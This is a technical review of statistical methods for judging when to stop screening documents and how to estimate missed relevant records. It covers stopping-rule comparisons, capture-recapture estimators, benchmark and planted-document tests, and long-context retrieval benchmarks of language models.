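Most papers on stopping rules propose a new rule and test it against a few others, and the collections and rankings often differ between papers. Repke and colleagues tested 15 rules on the same 223 simulated reviews of 81 collections, which had an average of 3,600 records. Each review began with 500 random records and then followed the ranking. The table gives some of their results for a target of 95% recall. Extra reading is the share of the records still unread at the ideal stopping point that the team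 went on to read. It is negative if the team stopped too early.

| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Average recall at stopping | Average extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Control set (QBCB) | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| Total estimated from ranking scores, with a confidence interval | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Curve fitted to the finds | 23% | 84% | 37% |
| Early random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
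| Point process | 60% | 53% | about 0% |
| Total estimated from ranking scores alone | 91% | 24% | −28% |

The point-process rule's average of zero is misleading because it combines reviews that stopped much too early with others that stopped much too late. The table omits run-length rules because they have no recall target. Their average recall was about 34%.

The hypergeometric test was the only rule that never stopped early at any of the four recall targets, which ranged from 80% to 99%, but it was very conservative. A rule with 95% confidence can miss its target in up to 5% of runs, so one that never misses involves more reading than that confidence level requires. Repke and colleagues found that lowering the confidence level cut the extra reading by 23% on average without making the test unsafe.

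The paper declares that one of its authors, Müller-Hansen, helped devise the test. The reviews had no random sampling at the end, so the version tested appears to be quasi-sampling, which relies on a good ranking. The software in these simulations picked the best of several models as it went along, which most screening tools probably don't do. The comparison also left out collections with fewer than 1,000 records and those where relevant records were extremely rare, so it provides little evidence about cases like Radjenovic.

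Results for other rules differ widely between studies. The knee rule stops when relevant documents start turning up much more slowly. On Li and Kanoulas's medical reviews, it averaged more than 99% recall after 29% to 42% of the reading. Repke and colleagues found the original version so unreliable that they modified it, and even then a tenth of its results had recall of 36% or less.

### What published reviews report

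Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews published between 2017 and 2024 by Cochrane and two similar organisations. In 96 of them, software excluded some records that no person had read. Fifty-seven of those 96 gave no stopping criterion, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations of excluding records this way.

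Many of these reviews used a Cochrane classifier that discards records unlikely to describe a randomised trial. Their missing detail would be the score threshold for discarding records. This isn't quite the same as the point at which people stopped reading, but readers need it just as much to judge what the review may have missed.

Scotti and colleagues could classify the stopping criteria in 38 reviews. Twenty aimed at a recall target, and all but one of those used a statistical method. Nine excluded records below a fixed probability of relevance, with cutoffs from 0.1% to 70%, and none gave evidence for its choice. Four adjusted the rule as they went, for example by stopping after a run of irrelevant records. Another four stopped when they were finding almost no new relevant records, and one stopped based on time spent.

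Callaghan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Cochrane's handbook neither recommended stopping early nor explained how to tell a well-justified stopping rule from a poor one. Only one of the major screening tools that Repke and colleagues list has a built-in statistical stopping test.

### Stopping when the decision is settled

All of these rules are based on finding a given share of the relevant documents, but people usually read documents to decide something. A few studies may be enough to show that a medical test is accurate, and finding the rest then wouldn't change that conclusion.

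*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies this idea to reviews of diagnostic tests. Its main rule, Confidence Boundary, updates an estimate of the test's accuracy with each relevant study. If the question is whether the test detects at least 75% of cases, for example, reading stops when the 95% confidence interval for that share lies entirely above or below 75%.

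The rule was tested on 135 sets of results from published reviews. For the share of cases detected, the decision at the stopping point matched the decision based on all the studies 92.6% of the time, although only 42% of the relevant studies had been found by then on average. For false alarms, with a threshold of 10%, the decisions matched 97% of the time with 31% of the studies.

A version of the knee rule did surprisingly well in the same experiment. On the share of cases detected, it saved slightly more reading than Confidence Boundary (74.7% against 74.1%), and its decisions matched 98.1% of the time. Confidence Boundary was better at identifying when the evidence was inconclusive, and it stopped or kept reading appropriately in 80% of cases, compared with 58.5% for the knee rule.

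Confidence Boundary also checks its interval after every relevant study, so the usual 95% guarantee doesn't hold when it stops. Fletcher and Stevenson warn that estimates from a few studies can be unstable. The studies the software finds first may also differ from the rest, which is the bias that high recall is meant to prevent.

A second paper puts a price on reading. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, compare the cost of the next document with the most it could be worth. The rule is to continue only if

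chance that the next document matters × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

The value of knowing the truth is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the reader knew the answer for certain. It is small when the reader is already nearly sure or when a wrong decision would do little harm.

One of their examples is a patent search. An adviser has to decide whether to file an application, and a single earlier document describing the invention is enough to make filing a mistake. If the adviser has found no such document, the probability that one exists becomes

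b = b₀M / (b₀M + 1 − b₀)

where b₀ is the probability before reading and M is the chance of having found nothing so far if such a document does exist. Suppose that b₀ is 50% and that each of the first three documents would have had a 40% chance of being relevant. If none of them is, M is 0.6³, or 0.216, and b falls to about 18%.

In one of their settings, the adviser abandons an application only when at least 80% sure that an earlier document exists, and reading a document costs one thousandth of the total stakes. Under the rule, the first document is worth reading if, assuming a relevant one exists, it has more than a 2% chance of being relevant. After the three misses above, that chance must be about 16% for the fourth document to be worth reading.

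The rule therefore stops very early. In a test on 1,000 applications, half of which had a relevant earlier document, it read 3.4 documents on average and made the right decision 89.1% of the time. QBCB read 2,148 and was always right, but scored much worse once the cost of reading was subtracted. At the price chosen for the test, reading 2,148 documents costs more than twice the total stakes, so even a right decision could not recover the cost. The test also set the cost of filing a bad application at a quarter of the cost of abandoning a good one.

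The 89.1% combines two kinds of application with different error rates. Under this setting, the rule advises abandoning an application only if it has found an earlier document, so it can't go wrong when none exists. All of its roughly 109 mistakes must therefore come from the 500 applications that did have an earlier document. The adviser would have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find in about 22% of those. Reading a fixed 100 documents for each application would have cut that to about 8%.

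Someone claiming that no relevant document exists can use the same calculation with a much higher penalty for being wrong. The calculation also requires the probability that each ranked document would be relevant if the claim were false. Fletcher and Stevenson estimated these probabilities from 500 other applications with known earlier documents, and warn that the estimates may be less accurate where labelled examples are scarce.

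## Capture-recapture: estimating missed documents from the overlap of searches

If two people search the same corpus separately and find mostly the same relevant documents, there are probably few left to find. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two or more searches to estimate how many relevant documents all of them missed. It doesn't need a random sample and takes almost no extra work once the searches are finished, but it relies on strong assumptions about how the searches work.

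The method comes from counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently for waterfowl in 1930. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of the next catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

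### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

Suppose search A finds 60 relevant documents and search B finds 50, with 40 in common. A finds 40 of B's 50 documents, or 80%. If A also finds 80% of all relevant documents, the total is 60/0.8, or 75.

More generally, let N be the total number of relevant documents, a and b the numbers that the two searches found, and m the number they both found. If A finds any given relevant document with probability a/N, and B independently finds it with probability b/N, both find it with probability ab/N². Setting this equal to m/N, the share that both actually found, gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

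N ≈ ab/m

The two searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different documents, so they missed an estimated five. Their joint recall is 70/75, or 93%.

Here, B's 50 documents serve the same purpose as the relevant documents in a control set. But a control set is a random sample of the corpus, and B's documents are only the ones B could find.

### Chapman's correction and an interval

The formula gives an infinite total if the searches have nothing in common. Chapman proposed a version in 1951 that works better with small numbers:

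N ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

In the example it gives 61 × 51/41 − 1, or 74.9. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, give the variance that usually goes with it:

(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

The variance comes to 8.8, so the standard deviation is about 3. Going 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval from 69 to 81. The searches have already found 70 documents, so the lower end rises to 70, and the interval for the number missed is zero to about 11.

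Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's estimate is often too low. They calculate the average number missed exactly, treating every possible total as equally likely beforehand:

(a − m + 1)(b − m + 1)/(m − 2)

For the example, this gives 6.1 missed documents, compared with Chapman's 4.9. The gap is much larger when the overlap is small. If the searches find 20 and 10 documents with three in common, Chapman's formula gives about 30 missed documents and the exact average is 144. Neither figure is very useful, because an overlap of three is compatible with a wide range of totals.

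### The assumptions

Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, list four assumptions. Applied to documents, they are:

1. The corpus is closed, so no documents enter or leave it between the searches.
2. Whoever compares the results matches them correctly, recognising every shared document and no others.
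3. Every relevant document has the same chance of being found by a given search.
4. The searches are independent, so one search finding a document doesn't change the chance that the other finds it.

If documents are added between the searches but none are removed, the estimate applies to the corpus at the time of the second search. If some are added and others are removed, the estimate is too high for both dates.

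Matching errors can have a large effect on the estimate. Van Goethem and colleagues compared *Salmonella* cases reported to a national reference centre with those reported by a smaller network of laboratories, matching patients by date of birth, gender and postal code. After they dropped incomplete records, the two sources held 11,017 and 4,548 cases, with 3,869 in common, and Chapman's formula gave a total of 12,950. Keeping the incomplete records, which couldn't be matched, raised the estimate to 15,350. An estimate of relevant documents can rise in the same way if one search returns an email, the other returns a forwarded copy, and the two are counted as different documents.

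The last two assumptions are harder to check. Two searches provide three counts: the documents that only A found, those that only B found, and those that both found. The formula uses all three counts to estimate three unknowns (the total and each search's chance of finding a document), which leaves no data to test whether the searches are independent.

### Documents that neither search can find

Suppose the corpus in the example also holds 75 relevant documents that neither search can match, perhaps because both searches look for "side letter" and these documents say "supplementary understanding". A still finds 60 documents, B still finds 50, and they still have 40 in common, so the estimated total is still 75.

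The true total is now 150. The searches have found 70, so their joint recall is 47%, not 93%. The interval still ends at 81, well below the true total, because it allows only for chance variation among documents that the searches could have found.

This also makes the searches dependent. A finds 40% of all 150 documents and B finds a third. If the searches were independent, they would have about 20 documents in common, but they have 40. Because the overlap is twice as large as expected, the estimated total is half the correct one. The searcher can't tell that the overlap is too large, because calculating the expected overlap requires knowing the total.

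The estimate can be too low even when every relevant document can be found. Suppose that each of two searches finds 80% of 100 easy documents and 20% of 100 hard ones, and that the searches are independent for any one document. On average, each search finds 100 documents, and the two have 64 easy documents and four hard ones in common. The estimated total is 100 × 100/68, or about 147, although the true total is 200. The formula therefore implies that the searches missed about 15 documents, when they actually missed 68.

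Two searches are positively dependent when a document found by one is more likely than average to be found by the other. This increases the overlap, which is in the denominator, so the estimate is too low. One cause is that some documents are harder to find than others. Another is contact between the searchers, for example if one borrows the other's search terms or follows up the references in documents the other found.

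Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. In *Searching for Controlled Trials of Complementary and Alternative Medicine*, eight specialised databases held 255 trials from 2005 that were not in PubMed, and only 10% of these were in more than one database. The two largest sources, Acubriefs and CINAHL, held 152 and 62 trials and can have shared at most 14, so Lincoln-Petersen would give a total of at least 673. Databases that specialise in different parts of the literature overlap little, even if few trials are missing from all of them.

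If the two searches are independent, only one of them needs to satisfy the equal-chance assumption. Replacing B with a control set would meet this condition, but it requires reading a random sample, which capture-recapture is meant to avoid.

### Chao's lower bound

With three or more searches, the number of times that each document turns up gives some information about difficulty. If many documents have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. Let f₁ be the number of documents that exactly one search found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Chao's estimate of the number missed is

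f₁² / (2f₂)

Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) apply capture-recapture with a single human reader in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*. Five ranking methods take turns proposing documents, and the software records which methods have proposed each relevant one. In their worked example, 120 of the 2,481 documents are relevant, and the reader has found 92 of them after 500 decisions. Of those 92, 40 had been proposed by only one method, 33 by two, and 19 by three or more.

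The formula gives 40²/66, or about 24 missed documents, when the true number is 28. The estimated total is 116, with a 95% interval from 103 to 145. A related model that uses all the counts gives 125. Both totals are close to the true 120, although this is one run on one collection. Bron and colleagues also offer a cautious stopping rule based on the upper end of the interval. In this example, that rule would put recall at 63%, below the true 77%.

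The formula gives a lower bound because of how it treats difficulty. Suppose that the number of times the searches find a document follows a Poisson distribution, with an average λ that can differ between documents. Then f₀, the number missed, is on average the sum of e^(−λ) over all relevant documents. Likewise, f₁ is the sum of λe^(−λ), and 2f₂ is the sum of λ²e^(−λ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

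f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂

so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal when every document is equally easy to find.

The bound holds only on average, so the estimate from a particular set of searches can be too high. The Poisson model also works best when each search has only a small chance of finding any given document. With five equally good searches and documents that are equally easy to find, the formula on average gives 1.25 times the true number missed. Multiplying by 4/5 corrects this and would reduce the 24 in the example to about 19.

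The bound can also be far too low. A document that no search can find has a λ of zero, so it adds one to f₀ and nothing to f₁ or f₂. Any number of such documents could exist without changing the estimate.

Bron and colleagues argue that their five methods search independently, because one method finding a document doesn't change another's chance of finding it. But this doesn't rule out documents that are hard for all five methods to find. If there are such documents, Chao's formula gives only a lower bound on the number missed.

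### Log-linear models

Three searches, A, B and C, divide the documents they find into seven groups, such as those that only A found and those that A and B found but C didn't. A log-linear model fits the sizes of these groups and predicts the size of the eighth, the documents that all three missed. It can include a term for each pair of searches, which allows that pair to overlap more or less than independent searches would.

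With all three pairs included, the estimate is

missed = (ABC × A × B × C) / (AB × AC × BC)

where each letter or combination stands for the number of documents that exactly those searches found. This assumes that the association between A and B is the same among documents that C found as among those it missed. The model has seven terms for seven groups, so it fits any data perfectly, and a good fit is therefore no evidence that the assumption is true.

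The table extends the example of easy and hard documents to three searches. It shows the average results, calculated with Chao's formula above, when each search finds 80% of the easy documents.

| Relevant documents in the corpus | Actually missed by all three searches | Chao's estimate | Log-linear estimate with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy, 100 hard (each search finds 20% of these) | 52 | 24 | 52 |
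| 100 easy, 100 very hard (each search finds 10% of these) | 74 | 14 | 29 |
| 100 easy, 100 hard (20%), 75 impossible to find | 127 | 24 | 52 |

The log-linear model gets the first row exactly right because 80% and 20% are symmetric around one half. In the second row, the hard documents are harder to find than in the first, and the model's estimate is less than half the number missed. In the third row, neither method's estimate includes any of the 75 documents that no search can find.

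The choice of terms can also change the estimate greatly. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* (Poorolajal, Mohammadi and Farzinara, 2017) compared three registers in an Iranian province, which together listed 2,281 people. Estimates of the number of people missing from all three ranged from 4,010 to 39,641 across eight models.

They chose a model that estimated 14,868, saying it had the best scores on two standard measures for comparing models. But in their own table, the model with all pairs included, which estimated 39,641, scored better on both. They also warn that these measures only rank the models and can't show whether all of them fit badly. The registers overlapped very little, and the paper says its estimate may well be too high.

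The differences are smaller in literature searches but still matter. *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (2011) compared models chosen by hand with models chosen by an automatic procedure. For a gastroenterology review, the hand-chosen models gave an estimate of 82 missing articles and the automatically chosen models gave 127. For a haematology review, the estimates were 140 and 188.

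### Use in systematic reviews

Spoor and colleagues looked for randomised trials published in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* between January 1984 and October 1994. They searched the Medline database and, separately, went through the journal by hand. They estimated that there were 160 articles in total, with a 95% interval from 158 to 164, and that the two searches together had missed two. The hand search missed articles through human error, and the Medline search missed articles because of poor indexing or uninformative abstracts. These causes are different enough to make it plausible that the two searches were independent.

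Other researchers have proposed capture-recapture as a stopping rule, where reviewers keep searching further databases until the number of relevant documents found is close enough to the estimated total. Kastner, Straus and Goldsmith (2007), in *Estimating the Horizon of articles to decide when to stop searching*, tried this on a finished review of software that helps doctors manage osteoporosis. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, reported results for two stages of the same review.

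The review had searched four databases. After reading titles and abstracts, the reviewers had 1,246 possibly relevant articles, and the model estimated a total of 1,838, so an estimated 592 were missing. After reading full texts, they had 42 of an estimated 49 articles, or 86%, although the abstract gives 81%. Both studies were retrospective, and their abstracts don't report any attempt to find the missing articles. The studies show that a reviewer can calculate the estimate, but not that it would have been safe to use it to decide when to stop searching.

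Intervals from such studies vary widely. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (2013) examined a review of ways to measure the quality of trauma care. The review included 40 articles, and the estimated total was 43 (interval 40 to 46). The paper suggests that reviewers might stop once they have found 80% of the estimated total.

Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles*, applied the method to a review of ward rounds in critical care. The review included 38 of an estimated 48 articles, or 79%, which almost meets the 80% rule. But the interval for the total ran from 39 to 131, so recall could have been as low as 29% even if all the assumptions held.

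*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall et al., 2019) used capture-recapture for a narrower purpose, to check how completely it had matched studies to their PubMed records. The paper simulated limiting the searches for 2,512 Cochrane reviews to PubMed. In 19% of the reviews, the main result changed by at least 5% or no usable data remained. The simulation depended on knowing which of the 16,088 included studies had a PubMed record. Marshall and colleagues matched studies to records in three ways and used the overlap to estimate that they had found 98.8% of the records.

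That figure measures how well they matched records, not how well a PubMed search finds studies. The simulation assumed that a search would find every study with a record. But Marshall and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of 120 reviews in which Medline, the main part of PubMed, contained 92.3% of the relevant articles, while the reviews' search strategies found only 72.6%.

Capture-recapture remains uncommon in this field. Cooper, Varley-Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review identifies six metrics and one method*, examined 50 studies that compared database searching with other ways of finding literature, and only two used capture-recapture. The paper repeats an earlier criticism that nobody had properly explored whether the searches are independent.

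### Checks against another count

The worked example from Bron and colleagues is a direct test because people had already labelled the whole collection. Most other checks are less direct. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) used the reference lists of two 2007 literature reviews to estimate the number of articles on their topic. The estimate was close to the number of pre-2008 articles in a highly cited 2010 review, but that review could also have missed articles, perhaps the same ones.

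The Belgian *Salmonella* study has a better comparison. Capture-recapture suggested that the national reference centre had received 85% of diagnosed cases between 2016 and 2020. Van Goethem and colleagues also asked all 121 licensed laboratories how many cases they had diagnosed in 2019. All but five answered, and after adjusting for those five, the researchers estimated the centre's coverage at 83%.

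The agreement may be partly due to the smaller network's design, which spread its laboratories evenly across the country, so their cases may have resembled a random sample of all diagnosed cases. Two keyword searches written by people with similar ideas about the topic don't have this advantage.

### Two runs of one AI model

An AI model can search a corpus twice in a few minutes, but the two runs aren't independent, because they use the same model and often the same instructions and search tool. If the runs differ only because of randomness in the model's output, comparing their results can show which documents a run might miss by chance, but not which ones the model would miss every time.

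In the example with 75 documents that can be found and 75 that can't, suppose each run finds a random 80% of the first group. After ten runs, the model will almost certainly have found all 75, nearly all of them many times. Chao's formula will then give an estimate of zero missing documents, although recall is 50%.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's formula to repeated samples from language models and states this limit. Its estimates cover outputs the chosen sampling process has not yet drawn, but not those it could never produce.

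Two different models are better, but they may still share an index, the list of documents and words that a search tool uses to find matches. If the index has no text for a scanned letter, neither model can find it by its wording. If the tool shows only its top ten results, both models will miss documents that it ranks lower for the kinds of queries they tend to write.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared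 developers and similar designs.

Another of their experiments is closer to a document search. Simulated firms used language models to rank job applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

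*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. By analogy, running several models and keeping every document that any of them finds may well improve recall, even though their agreement is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

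These studies measured wrong answers and rankings, so they don't show how often two models miss the same document in a search, but they do make independence a poor default assumption. Capture-recapture works better with searches that fail for different reasons, such as a keyword search and a person reading the files in date order.

### When both searches find nothing

If two searches both look for a document that says X and neither finds one, a, b and m are all zero. Lincoln-Petersen gives 0/0, which is undefined. Chapman's formula gives

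(0 + 1)(0 + 1)/(0 + 1) − 1 = 0

The variance is also zero, so the 95% interval runs from zero to zero. Taken at face value, this would mean that the corpus certainly contains no such document.

But the formula would give the same answer if both searchers had misspelt X, or if neither search had run, because it uses only the numbers of relevant documents found. When those are all zero, they don't show how good the searches were. If more searches also find nothing, Chao's estimate is still zero. A random sample with no relevant documents does limit how many could remain, because the limit comes from the sample's size and the random draw.

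Two empty searches are evidence that the corpus contains no relevant document only if there is some other reason to think they would have found one. If each search had an 80% chance of finding it, and they were independent, the chance that both would miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always miss the same documents, that chance is 20%. Searches that found nothing can't establish either the 80% or the independence, so the searcher has to test both on documents already known to be in the corpus.

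## Testing a search with known and planted documents

Another way to test a search is to check whether it returns specific documents that it should. These can be documents already known to be relevant, or documents written for the test and planted in the corpus. Either kind works even when relevant documents are too rare to find by random sampling. The weakness is that the result describes the test documents, and the documents the search missed may be harder to find.

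### Benchmark lists

A benchmark list contains relevant documents that people gathered without using the search under test. The search's relative recall is the share of the list that it returns. If the list has 50 documents and the search returns 40, relative recall is 80%.

In *What works in conservation?*, Dicks, Wright and colleagues (2016) used a benchmark list to test their search for studies of how farmers can encourage the natural enemies of crop pests. Librarians searched two databases and retrieved 33,852 records. The benchmark consisted of 83 papers from preliminary database searches and 264 titles that researchers had found by going through the full contents of three journals. The search returned about 56% of the benchmark. Dicks and colleagues call this relatively low, attribute it to the breadth of the question, and say they had no resources to refine the search terms further.

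If those papers were a random sample of all the relevant ones, a list that long would put recall within about five percentage points of 56%. But they weren't a random sample, and the bias could go either way. The search terms covered only habitat management, while the researchers going through the journals also collected studies of other practices, such as crop rotation. If the 264 titles included some of those studies, which the search had little chance of finding, then 56% is too low an estimate of its recall for habitat management studies.

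More often, a benchmark list makes a search look too good. People compile these lists from memory, from the references in earlier reviews, or from a quick search with the obvious keywords. These methods favour well-known papers that describe their subject in the usual words, and almost any search will find those papers. In the previous section's example, a search finds 80% of the easy documents and 20% of an equal number of hard ones, so its recall is 50%. If nine-tenths of the benchmark list is easy, its relative recall is 74%.

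Reading whole journals, as the conservation researchers did, avoids relying on keywords, but the result represents only those journals. The worst choice is a list of documents that the search found earlier, because its relative recall on them will always be 100%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari exclude such lists from their guarantees, which require a random sample of all relevant documents.

A benchmark list is more reliable for exposing a fault in a search than for certifying the search. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested an embedding search, which turns each passage into a list of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Each question had two to four known supporting facts, spread over different news articles. The top ten passages included at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of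 them for only 19%. Checking only whether the search had found something relevant would not have revealed how often it missed other facts.

In another experiment, the questions referred to a scientific paper by its first author or a few words of its title, but the paper's individual paragraphs often mentioned neither. Adding the title to every paragraph before indexing raised the share of questions for which the top ten results contained all the known evidence from 43.5% to 61%. As with an elusion test, anyone who improves a search this way needs a fresh list to test the new version.

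### Estimating the total from planted documents

Software testers sometimes put deliberate errors into a program to see how many of them a colleague finds. The same method works for documents. Suppose somebody plants S relevant documents in the corpus, and the search finds s of them along with n real ones. If the search finds the same share of real documents as of planted ones, and N is the number of real ones, then n/N = s/S, so

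N ≈ nS/s

In the running example, the search found 90 relevant documents. If it also found 40 of 50 planted ones, the estimated total is 90 × 50/40, or about 113, and estimated recall is 80%.

But if the corpus holds 580 relevant documents, as it does when elusion is 1%, recall is 16%. In that case, the planted documents were much easier to find than the real ones. If they had been equally hard to find, the search would have found about eight of the 50, and the estimated number of relevant documents would have been 90 × 50/8, or about 563.

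This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula from the previous section, with planted documents in place of marked fish. But the biologist marks fish that already live in the lake, whereas planted documents come from outside the collection. They may be easier to find than the relevant documents already there, and we can't tell from S, s and n whether they are.

### Why 59 out of 59 shows 95% detection

Planted documents can also put a lower bound on the detection rate, the chance that the search finds a document of the planted kind. The calculation is the same as for a control set in which the search found every relevant document. If the detection rate is below 95%, the search will find all of 59 planted documents less than 5% of the time, so finding all 59 shows a rate of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. If the search misses one of the 59, the bound falls to about 92%. Showing 95% while allowing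 for one miss requires 93 planted documents.

Unlike the estimate nS/s, this bound doesn't depend on how many real documents the search found. It is the same when the search found none, so planted documents are useful for claims that no relevant documents exist.

The calculation treats each planted document as a separate trial. Fifty-nine copies of one letter with the names changed are closer to a single trial, because a search that finds one will probably find them all. The planted documents also have to go through the same processing as the real ones. If the real letters are scans and the planted ones are clean text files, the test skips the step where the scanning software misreads words.

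If a search always returns a fixed number of documents, such as the top 1,000, then 59 planted documents near the top push 59 others out of the results. The searcher can avoid this by recording the score of the 1,000th document before planting any, and counting a planted document as found if it scores at least that high.

### When planted text repeats the query

The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to documents like the planted ones. If the query is "side letter" and all 59 planted documents contain that phrase, the search finds them all. But the 95% bound doesn't cover any relevant documents that instead say "supplementary understanding", mention a discount that "we agreed to keep out of the contract", or contain "side 1etter" because of a scanning error.

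Experiments with language models show how much wording can matter. In a common test, called needle in a haystack, the model has to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. The question often repeats words from the sentence. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses 58 pairs of questions and hidden sentences that share almost no words, so the model has to infer the connection between them. The sentences were placed at different depths in texts of different lengths, with 7,540 tests at each length.

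GPT-4o, one of the better models, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Eleven of the 13 models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. The short texts are a control. They show that a model knows the connection and can make it when there is little else to read, so the lower scores on longer texts come from failing to find the sentence.

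These are older models, and some newer ones do much better. Banerjee and colleagues hid sentences from the same test in texts of up to a million characters. One sentence says that Stuart has been vegan for years. The easier question is who can't eat fish-based meals. The harder one is who can't eat Brandade, which also requires knowing that Brandade contains fish. Each figure in the table is the number of correct answers out of 16 when the model answered without citations.

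| Model | Easier question, 10,000 characters | Easier question, 1 million | Harder question, 10,000 characters | Harder question, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the danger most clearly. It scored perfectly on the easier question at both lengths, so someone who ran only that test would have thought it reliable at a million characters. On the harder question about the same hidden sentences, its score fell from 16 to 6 at the longer length.

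Even a score of 16 out of 16 shows only that the detection rate is at least about 83%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker still because the 16 tests used only four different hidden sentences, each placed at four depths.

Small models that people can run on their own computers do far worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results on *NOLIMA* questions without any added aids. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4%. On another question-answering task, both models still scored at least 75% at 32,000 tokens. The tasks differ in more than word overlap, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

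In all of these tests the model was given the entire text. A search tool that passes on only the best matches can leave out the sentence the model needs. When Banerjee and colleagues ran an embedding search on the harder questions, it had to return more than 202,000 of the million characters, about a fifth of the text, to include all the evidence. The search evidently did not match "vegan" closely enough with "Brandade", although embedding searches are meant to match meaning instead of exact words.

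The surrounding text also affects results. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, notes that a planted sentence is easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to the text around it. Banerjee and colleagues also hid pairs of facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered at least 93% of those questions correctly at every length up to 700,000 characters. In the book text at 700,000 characters, it got 9 of 16 easier questions and 8 of 16 harder ones right. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the relevant passage in place and varied the others. Passages that a search tool had picked as similar to the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages.

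A better test uses several kinds of planted document, such as ones that repeat the query's words, paraphrase them, only imply the point, or contain scanning errors. Ideally, the people who write them know what the documents should say but haven't seen the query. The searcher then reports the share found of each kind separately, because a combined rate depends on how many of each kind were planted.

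If the search finds all 59 of 59 test documents of each kind, we can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 95% for every kind. The 5% error allowance doesn't need to be split between the kinds. If the rate for any one kind is below 95%, the search has less than a 5% chance of finding all 59 documents of that kind, and so less than a 5% chance of passing the whole test. The result doesn't apply to real documents of other kinds.

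### Stress tests with altered documents

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a more formal version that starts from real documents. The searcher draws a random sample of relevant documents and makes altered copies of each, using a method fixed in advance. The method could be a paraphrasing model, a program that imitates scanning errors, or a rule for misspelling words. An altered copy escapes if the search would not return it.

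The result is a stress-test certificate, which bounds two rates: the share of relevant documents with at least one altered copy that escapes, and the average share of a document's copies that escape. Suppose 300 documents have five copies each, and exactly one copy escapes for 30 of the documents and no copies of the others do. The first rate in this sample is 10% and the second is 2%. The first rate tends to rise with the number of copies per document, because there are more chances for one to escape, so it is hard to interpret without that number.

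To bound the second rate, the searcher picks one of the five copies of each document at random and counts how many picked copies escape. Each document then contributes a single yes or no, so the exact binomial formula applies. With 300 documents, no escapes and a 2.5% error probability for each bound, the upper bound on each rate is 1.22%. Averaging over all five copies and using a standard general-purpose inequality would give a bound 7.8 percentage points above the observed rate.

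If the searcher includes the unaltered document among its copies, every ordinary miss counts as an escape, so the bound on the first rate also bounds the share of relevant documents that the search misses.

The certificate covers only the alterations that the searcher declared. Passing a test with one model's paraphrases doesn't show that the search would find a paraphrase by a different model, or by a lawyer trying to be discreet. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say the certificate is not a general guarantee about meaning. They illustrate the method only with calculations, so how real searches would perform is unknown.

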